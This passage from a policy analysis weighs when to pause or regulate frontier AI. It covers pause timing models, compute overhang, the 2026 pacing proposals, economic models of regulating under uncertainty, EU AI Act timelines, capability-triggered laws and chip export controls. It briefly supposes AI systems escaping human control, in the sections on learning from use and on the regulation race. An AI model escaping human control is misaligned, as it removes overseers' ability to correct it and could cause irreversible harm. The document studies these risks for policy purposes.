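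The case for going fast and pausing near the end depends on how useful advanced AI could be for safety research. Gan reports that Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of people already alive, argues that a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one because stronger models can make safety research more productive. The AI Futures Project likewise writes that "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". It argues that haste is most dangerous at that stage and that the AI systems available by then could help with alignment and governance.

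An earlier pause protects people for longer, because knowledge gained at the start of takeoff reduces the hazard at every later stage. The systems in use during an early pause are also still fairly safe. Gan compared starting dates for a 12-month pause in which labs move their research computing power to safety. The starting date that reduces risk most depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and on how much early knowledge still applies to the final models.

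| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if it starts at once | Chance of catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

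Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only when safety research improves and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the best time to start is halfway through takeoff, and starting then lowers the risk by only three percentage points compared with pausing at once. Someone who favours a late pause could reasonably object that a threefold improvement in safety research is too small. Capability research becomes ten times as productive over the same period in Gan's model, and if safety research kept up, the best pause might come later.

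A late pause is also easy to mistime. Suppose the regulator limits the hazard to 0.15 per month, and the assumptions in the last row of the table hold. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 then meet the limit. Labs that pause sooner don't learn enough to protect people from the final models, and by any later date the hazard has already exceeded the limit. The regulator would have to recognise a window of about ten weeks while AI was improving faster than ever.

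Both sides of this dispute are talking about takeoff. A pause at month 0 is early in Gan's model, but it would seem late to someone who wants to stop development years before AI can automate its own engineering. The model gives little guidance on a pause that early. Existing systems would add little hazard during it, but knowledge gained then would have more time to become outdated.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

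If labs keep adding chips during a pause, they can move faster once it ends, an effect called a compute overhang. Gan notes that Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire, and that the AI Futures Project warns of a very fast takeoff after an international agreement that leaves computing power unused.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff postpones its end by only about five months. After the pause, labs that go back to spending half their computing power on research complete in about 11 months what would otherwise have taken them 18.

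Gan replies that moving faster after a pause can itself reduce risk, because people spend less time with each dangerous model. If a 12-month pause happens at the start and nobody learns anything about safety during it, waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the faster takeoff afterwards removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because waiting with a more powerful model is more dangerous.

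This reply assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang tend to doubt this, because a sudden jump gives developers less chance to notice problems. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the faster takeoff could add more risk than it removes.

A regulator could also stop labs from using all the extra chips. After a year's pause, labs have four times as much computing power, so they can follow the original 18-month path with 12.5 per cent of their computing power instead of 50. The rest could go to safety research or serving customers. An overhang is therefore dangerous mainly when a pause ends without any limit on the development that follows.

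### What a regulator can promise

Regulators would like to promise that AI will stay below some level of danger and that delay will not let a rival country take the lead. Whether they can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the paper on ceilings, Gan examines a limit of 0.0492 a month on total hazard, roughly a 1.6 per cent monthly risk from each of three companies, combined with a maximum delay of 12 months.

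Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If labs devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2. Labs have 30 months, because a full-speed takeoff takes 18 and the permitted delay adds 12. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the 12-month limit on delay.

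Gan's own policy keeps both if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. Labs spend a year entirely on safety, then follow the full-speed path, putting all their spare computing power into safety. At that lower productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, the initial safety work could be cut to 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent.

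So a regulator that knows little about safety research has to choose which promise to risk. A limit on hazard controls the danger but could require a very long delay: 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. A rule about how labs use computing power fixes the delay but leaves the danger uncertain. Gan tested such rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting each rule to cause a year's delay:

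| Rule | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Early pause, with research computing power moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Limit on monthly hazard | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |

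The first two rules lower the risk in every case because they move computing power to safety early. The others cause most of their delay late in takeoff, when waiting is more dangerous, so they depend more on safety research being productive then. However, if safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous systems.

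A monthly limit also allows more total risk than it may appear to. If the hazard stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The total is far lower in the simulations because the hazard is well below the limit for most of that time.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The AI Futures Project proposed all four kinds of rule for the United States in August 2026. It would begin with a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It would then either set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, or allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Eventually, it would prefer to cap each company's risk at perhaps 1 per cent a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

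The project favours a cap partly because fixed shares of computing power cause most of their delay while AI is still fairly weak. Early delay is a strength on Gan's figures, since knowledge gained early protects people for longer. The two views differ mainly over how much more productive safety research will become as AI improves. A cap also needs assessors who can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and the project admits that companies would press them for low estimates.

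Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September and released detailed proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies and let the government block dangerous training. He also proposes what Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as a speed limit. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

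This speed limit resembles the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule but has a much shorter wait. It would have most effect late in takeoff, when a three-month-old model is far behind the newest one. On Gan's full-speed path, a 90-day wait would make capability research about 12 per cent less productive in month 6 and about 69 per cent less productive at the end. The real effect would be smaller because the wait would slow progress, which would keep old models closer to new ones. The proposal therefore suits people who think safety research will be most productive late in takeoff, provided governments pass the law in time.

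The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, asks them to adopt internal controls and outside audits but sets no speed limit. Gan argues that it therefore leaves the race as fast as before, and that better safety work could even speed it up. In the model, when every lab has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs take computing power away from customers to raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent.

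### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own, delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

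Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead and still hardly affect the date, because its rivals would keep working and its own smaller-scale research would continue. Gan's equations imply that even if every lab stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff, takeoff would end only about 15 days later than it otherwise would, because labs would use their additional chips to catch up.

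In Gan's model, two or three extra days of safety research at the usual rate would remove less than 1 per cent of later hazard. The delay could achieve more if Anthropic puts additional people and computing power into safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Better protection against theft, which the model doesn't include, could also matter a good deal.

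Even a much longer delay by one company would reduce risk far less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three labs cut its research share to the common rule's 0.06 per cent for the whole of takeoff, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs cut their shares to 0.06 per cent.

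Amodei nevertheless considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This case for an early pause doesn't depend on how much researchers learn during it. A deal would still face the problem of mutual restraint discussed above, because China might not keep to it.

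They also disagree about how much time safety research needs. According to Gan, Amodei argued in his September essay that slower progress could give safety researchers another year or two, and that today's models make their work far more productive than it was a few years ago. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff leaves a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, or about 6 per cent if safety research is twice as productive as Gan assumes.

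## Early regulation: waiting to learn or acting in time

Most of the measures discussed so far need a government to make rules, and the government has to decide when. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why the timing is hard. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

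The time left before transformative AI affects whether acting too early or waiting too long is the greater risk. If it is twenty years away, a government that regulates now does so with little knowledge and gives up years in which it could have learned more, but if it is only two years away, waiting to learn may leave no time to act.

### Too early and too late

Early rules may target the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with the strictest requirements for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules mid-negotiation for general-purpose models, which have no single use. If transformative AI is further away, there is more time for such surprises.

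Early rules can also protect established companies. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but takes half the revenue of a company with $10 million. If transformative AI is distant, such costs could keep out a newcomer that would have built something safer. If it is near, today's leaders will probably be the ones to build it anyway, and fewer competitors meant less risk in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues.

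Even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent when it seemed product liability law might expand.

Early action may also use up political support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects policymakers to take later warnings less seriously if campaigners dramatise a danger that then fails to appear (Clark 2025, *Import AI 405*). He saw an early sign of this backlash in the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models. But early action can also build support, since it is easier to strengthen a regulator that already has staff and legal powers than to create one. There is little evidence for either effect.

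One argument against waiting is that a rule that takes five years to prepare can't help in a two-year race. Another is that opposition grows as companies gain more to lose. In May 2026, a draft US order gave the government 90 days to review powerful models before their release. President Trump postponed signing it after industry objected, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order, Fortune (2026) reported.

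The technology itself can become harder to change. Gans points out that by the time a harm appears, developers may have invested so much in one design that safer alternatives are no longer practical. His example is nuclear power, where early choices followed military needs rather than safety or efficiency.

The arguments for early and late rules are compatible, because each depends on how much time is left. To choose when to regulate, a government needs to know how quickly it would learn by waiting and how long its rules would take to work. Economists have studied the first question, and recent legislation gives some evidence on the second.

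### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it is, the harm becomes apparent at a random time, and some sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

People learn only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes a harmful technology less likely, however few sectors are using it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance that the technology is harmful is 20 per cent, and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to reveal itself. A sector should adopt the technology when:

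Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which harm reveals itself, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed term is the lasting loss if it can't. It depends on the discount rate ρ, the two growth rates g_O and g_N, and the damage δ, which is measured as a multiple of output.

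Faster growth makes the new technology more useful, but it also makes the lasting loss larger, because damage grows with capability. In the example, the discount rate is 4 per cent. Raising the new technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year shrinks the gap between the two rates, ρ − g_N, from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, and the part of the loss that depends on this gap becomes seven times as large. By this formula, the first sector should adopt sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but the last should adopt later, in about year 59 instead of year 43. When damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption in every sector.

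The model doesn't include a date for transformative AI. If an earlier arrival means faster growth in capability, the result supports more caution about the most dangerous uses. But a regulator learns very little from a short wait. Two years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of harm from 20 to 18 per cent, while twenty years lower it to 8 per cent. A regulator that expects transformative AI in two years can't count on this kind of learning to settle the question before it arrives.

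### Learning from use

Gans (*Economic Policy*, 2025) objects that some harms become visible only when people use a technology. In his model, a regulator decides how much AI to allow in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of full adoption that the regulator allows.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit b of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d of 4. A regulator that couldn't learn would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 per cent. If it can learn and later withdraw AI, it should allow full adoption up to a chance of:

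(1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

Here δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) At δ = 0.9, the limit is 39 per cent. Between 25 and 39 per cent, the regulator accepts an expected loss now to find out whether AI is safe.

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning more makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one less cautious. With the same numbers, a regulator that puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent should allow about 69 per cent of full adoption at first, whereas without learning it should allow full adoption. At 27 per cent, it should allow about 45 per cent, whereas without learning it should allow none.

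A shorter time to transformative AI could mean a smaller δ, if the regulator might not get a second period to use what it learned. At δ = 0.1, the limit for reversible adoption drops from 39 to 27 per cent. With irreversible adoption, one regulator goes back to allowing everything and the other to allowing nothing. Experiments are therefore worth more when transformative AI is further away.

Whether to follow Acemoglu and Lensman's advice or Gans's depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Schools can learn how chatbots affect learning only by letting pupils use them, and they can change their policy afterwards. The danger of an AI system escaping human control would also become clear through use, but too late to undo the harm. Gans is concerned with milder harms, such as misinformation and job losses, and treats fears about AGI as a separate matter. His argument for faster adoption shouldn't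 be applied to systems whose first serious failure could be permanent.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns privately as it develops a technology. The company can't undo development, and it prefers to go further than society would. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule that works best in the worst case.

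That rule combines a fixed fee to take part with a hard limit on how far development can go, and adds no further tax on development. Below the limit, the company is free to respond to bad news. If even the company wants to stop, society would want it to stop too.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next stage of development would bring a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and the company would bear only 20 of that loss. The company would continue if it were more than 67 per cent sure of safety, but society would want it to be more than 91 per cent sure. A run of stages without accidents could keep the company's confidence between those levels. The company would then continue indefinitely, even though society would want it to stop at every stage.

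This model measures development rather than time, so the expected time to transformative AI matters only through its effect on what the regulator can learn. In the basic version the regulator learns nothing, which Koh and Sanguanmoo regard as an approximation of the short run, when companies learn faster than regulators can respond. A regulator that does learn should adjust the limit as its beliefs change. If transformative AI is near, the regulator would probably have to set the limit using what it knows today.

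### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting. The regulator limits the technology's level in each period and revises later limits as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best worst-case result whatever the company learns and however much it likes risk. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Amodei's proposed wait between model generations is a cruder rule of this type, since it fixes the delay in advance.

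Waiting is useful only if there is a later period in which to use what one learns. Suppose a technology is 80 per cent likely to be safe. It earns 1 per period if it is safe and loses 3 if it isn't. Nobody can withdraw it once it is approved, but waiting one period would reveal whether it is safe. Approving it immediately is worth 0.2 per period on average. With two periods left, waiting is better because it is worth 0.8, compared with 0.4 for immediate approval. With one period left, the regulator should approve, because waiting is worth nothing.

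This result assumes that all consequences end with the last period, so it does not show that a regulator should be less careful near the finish. Transformative AI might end the regulator's chance to choose but leave the consequences in place for a very long time. If approval settled the next 100 periods, waiting for one of them would be worth 79.2 and immediate approval 20. The case for delay near the finish therefore depends on the choice being hard to reverse and long-lasting, and on the regulator learning something useful during the delay.

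The table below compares the models. None of them includes a date for transformative AI, so the last column is an inference from how they work.

| Model | Source of learning | Can people undo adoption or development? | Effect of a nearer finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time alone | In some sectors | Less learned before the finish, but more caution if capability and damage grow faster |
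| Gans | Use of AI | Separate cases for yes and no | Less reason to experiment |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) | Development, seen only by the company | No | Limit rests on what the regulator knows today |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) | Scaling up and waiting | No | Less reason to wait, unless the consequences outlast the finish |

Economists also disagree about whether to restrict companies in advance. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reply that companies can't pay for losses larger than they are worth, which is one reason banks took excessive risks before 2008. Liability is suited to ordinary harms however soon transformative AI arrives, but it does little against a catastrophe, because there may be no court or solvent company left afterwards.

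In 2023, many researchers and public figures signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the largest models for six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo now think that request was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal. That is a reason to wait before making rules. However, we would also see a few years without disaster if only much stronger systems were dangerous, and this is how weak optimism arises in their own model.

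### How long rules take

The EU's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take:

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | – |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains full enforcement powers | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months |
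| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk systems inside regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

The high-risk rules cover uses such as assessing CVs, exams and loan applications. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). One reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates.

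Even postponing the rules took eight months. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The AI Office still received its full powers on time, as ComplexDiscovery had expected. Those powers matter more for transformative AI than the postponed rules do, because they cover general-purpose models. Legislators added the rules for such models after 2021, so the figure of five years and three months somewhat overstates how long those rules took.

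Voluntary agreements can move much faster. The companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and it covers board oversight as well as the controls and audits mentioned earlier (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

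The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, about four months after the signing, and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

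The accord is therefore quick partly because it requires less. Hiring an auditor takes weeks, while giving an auditor the legal power to stop a dangerous model would require a law. The United States might pass such a law faster than the EU passed its own, especially after a serious accident, so these two cases show only a range of possible timelines.

### Whether a rule arrives in time

A rule can help only if its lead time, counted from the decision, ends before transformative AI arrives. Suppose a law has a lead time of five years and three months, and a voluntary agreement has one of four months. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, a government would have had to propose the law by about September 2023, but it can wait until August 2028 to propose the agreement. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2046, the government can propose the law as late as September 2041.

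A regulator that misjudges when transformative AI will arrive will also misjudge this deadline. If it expects AI in 2046 but AI arrives at the end of 2034, it will think it can wait until 2041, although the last useful date for proposing the law is September 2029. A regulator that expects AI too early may settle for a weak agreement when there was time for a law.

Few people should be certain of a single date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends spreading one's expectations over many years rather than siding with either short or long forecasts. Suppose, then, that AI is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The table shows the chance that each measure takes effect first, when the median forecast is two years or twenty:

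| Measure and decision date | Median of 2 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, decided now | 89% | 99% |
| Agreement, decided in five years | 16% | 83% |
| Law, proposed now | 16% | 83% |
| Law, proposed in five years | 3% | 70% |

Waiting might still be worthwhile if it produces a better rule. With the twenty-year median, a five-year wait reduces the chance of being on time by about 16 per cent, so the later rule has to be at least 1.19 times as useful as the earlier one to make up for the delay. With the two-year median, it has to be about 5.7 times as useful. These figures are the same for the law and the agreement because they depend only on the ratio of the wait to the median.

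The calculation leaves out any good a rule does before transformative AI arrives, and counting it would favour acting early. It also leaves out the damage done by bad rules, such as those in the zones where Han and colleagues found that enforcement lowers developers' earnings. A harmful rule does more damage over twenty years than over two, so the risk of a mistake is a stronger reason to wait when transformative AI is distant.

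### Does regulation lose the race?

None of the learning models includes a rival country, but opponents of regulation often argue that a country that slows its own developers will lose to one that doesn't. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, that year's plan treated winning the race as a matter of national security.

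Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects such statements and calls the idea behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he rejects three assumptions that he argues the idea requires: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation considerably, and that the lead makes the country safer overall.

Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules for speed may therefore keep its advantage only briefly. Supporters of deregulation can answer that a brief lead is enough if it comes at the right moment. For example, a country that enters a six-month takeoff period three months ahead could reach much stronger AI first. Benchmark scores also don't show how many months separate two countries. Abiri's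 point is strongest when transformative AI is distant, because rivals then have many years to catch up.

Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. But car makers had years to adapt to emission standards, while AI companies may be only months apart. If a review held up all further work, a 90-day review would use up half of a six-month lead, and a 30-day review a sixth. Developers would lose less of their lead if they kept training the next model during the review. In a twenty-year race, a company could recover from either delay.

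The most important disagreement is over whether winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to increase cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to spread the means of making biological weapons, and eventually to produce AI that nobody can control. A lead doesn't protect a country from its own unsafe systems, and rivals may steal or copy them. The best reply is that a rule binds only the country that makes it. If a less careful rival wins as a result, the world may end up with more dangerous AI and a hostile power in charge of it.

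This disagreement depends partly on enmity (e), which determines the value of a rival's victory in Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs: 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe win. Suppose a country has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, its AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 30 per cent for its rival's AI if the rival wins. A safety rule halves the risk from the country's own AI to 10 per cent but lowers its chance of winning to 60 per cent. The rule is worthwhile if e is below about 0.71. A government that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) would reject it.

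If the race is longer, the same rule might lower the chance of winning by only two points, to 68 per cent. The rule would then be worthwhile even at e = 1, because the country's own chance of a safe win would rise from 56 to 61 per cent. The claim that regulation loses the race is therefore most plausible when the finish is near and the race is close. Even then, the claim can be wrong if a rule removes enough risk, and it doesn't apply to rules that both rivals adopt.

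In Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance gave a different reason for holding back, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". His argument concerns a young industry with a long future, while OpenAI's warning about 2030 concerns a close race. A government can believe both, but they favour different policies. A few months of delay won't decide the race if the industry has decades to grow, but a government can't wait for the industry to mature before setting rules if the race will be over by 2030.

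### Measures that help on any horizon

Clark's newsletter of March 2025 offers a way around the problem. He listed four measures that he considered useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- building a system of independent testing and measurement
- helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies

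Clark called these four measures "no regret" actions. But he also thought that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case they would "almost certainly not" be enough. A government might then need to take steps that it would regret if the forecast proved wrong. His examples were much stricter security that makes working in a lab unpleasant, mandatory testing by outsiders before a model's release, and loud public warnings about particular misuses. He did not say whether governments should act on the forecast.

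Not all four measures deserve the label. More chips and electricity would help AI companies go faster, which many people who expect transformative AI soon would regret a great deal. In Gan's model of a pause between countries, for example, growing computing power shortens the time left to respond to a breach. Clark also works for a company that needs both chips and electricity.

Independent testing is the strongest candidate for early regulation. It is a small burden compared with a pause, and it is useful even if AI turns out to be harmless. It also lets later rules take effect sooner, because a government that already has trained inspectors and accepted tests doesn't have to create them after passing a law. The EU had to delay its high-risk rules partly because it lacked this kind of preparation. Better security has a similar advantage, until staff find it intolerable and companies abandon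 it, as Clark feared.

### Laws that wait for a capability

A government could also pass a strict law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. The law would burden nobody until then, and the slow work of legislation would already be done if AI progressed quickly. Because the law is triggered by AI's actual progress, the government doesn't need to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

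Several AI companies have voluntary policies that require stronger safeguards once their models show dangerous abilities. The AI Act uses a simpler trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Officials can check the number of calculations before a model exists, but it is only a rough guide to capability. As developers learn to do more with the same number, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models.

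A law triggered by an AI capability still takes time to work, because someone has to detect the capability and companies then have to comply. Suppose a law takes effect when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the takeoff period then lasts 18 months. If companies have two years to comply, as they did between the AI Act's entry into force and its full enforcement, the law comes six months too late. If they have four months, the law has 14 months to do some good. If takeoff lasts only six months, a four-month compliance period leaves two months.

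Legislators could choose an earlier warning sign, such as AI that completes week-long software projects. This would give them more time, but the law might then take effect years before any serious danger. The shorter they expect takeoff to be, the earlier the trigger has to be and the more false alarms they must accept. Legislators who use a trigger therefore still have to forecast the takeoff period, even though they no longer have to forecast the horizon.

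Companies would also have reason to appear to stay just below a threshold. They could split a capability between several models, keep a strong model for internal use or report only favourable tests. Those that think transformative AI is close would gain most from hiding their progress. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 result suggests a remedy, since in their model the regulator should change the limit only when its own beliefs change. Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models would let the regulator form those beliefs without relying on what companies report.

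Future governments may also weaken the law before it takes effect. The Commission first proposed starting the EU's high-risk rules once the necessary standards were available, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*, but the final amendment set fixed dates. Tying the start date to standards also lets slow officials delay the rules, however fast AI is advancing. Legislators can guard against this by combining a capability trigger with a latest start date, so that the law applies from whichever comes first.

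## Chip export controls under near and distant expectations

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence before they sell the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls slow only one side, whereas fines, pledges and treaties can change how every competitor behaves. Their effects also change over time, so people who agree about the facts can still disagree about export controls if they expect transformative AI at different dates.

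### What controls do first and what they do later

Developers need huge numbers of chips to train and run large AI models. A Chinese developer that can't buy the best chips has to use fewer or worse ones, so it improves its models more slowly and can run fewer copies of them. This effect begins as soon as supplies run short.

The other effect takes years. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, buy from Chinese chipmakers instead, which spend the extra revenue on better designs and new factories. The Chinese government also has more reason to subsidise them. Once Chinese chips can replace American ones, the controls stop working, and the United States has lost a market and can no longer threaten to cut off supply.

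If the race ends before then, the United States gets a longer lead with few drawbacks. The longer lead could also make the race safer, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaders take more precautions when they are further ahead. But a follower that is short of chips might skip precautions to keep up.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made the expected AI timeline central to the debate in their January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, they want the United States to tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability".

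Brookings' commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes a different horizon. It argues that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were a few years away, but that AI progress had stalled, so strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Progress had not stalled, as the speed-up that METR later estimated at Anthropic shows. The argument may still be right if AI develops slowly. *US export controls on AI and semiconductors* (International Center for Law and Economics, 2025) had already argued that, in that case, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls will have helped it do so.

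A 2025 forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, argues that chip policy matters little whether transformative AI is near or distant. If AI takes off before 2028, it is too late to change where the chips are. If progress is gradual, the countries that use AI most will benefit, whoever makes the chips. A commenter who works on chip policy replied that this leaves out races that end between 2028 and about 2035. In such a race, the commenter argued, a country with ten times as much computing power could run ten times as many AI agents, even if its rival's models were equally good. The post's author later conceded that export controls probably would matter.

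### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates from 2026 put Chinese models anywhere from two months to a year behind American ones, partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The 4-month lag is an average for January to May 2026. It would equal the gap between the two countries only if the best Chinese model were always open and the best American model always closed.

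The choice of tests also affects how large the gap appears. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated a DeepSeek model in May, partly with tests that it keeps private. The results appeared in a forum discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter suggested that the gap was large either because DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks or because the US government had found that American models do best on tests only it can run.

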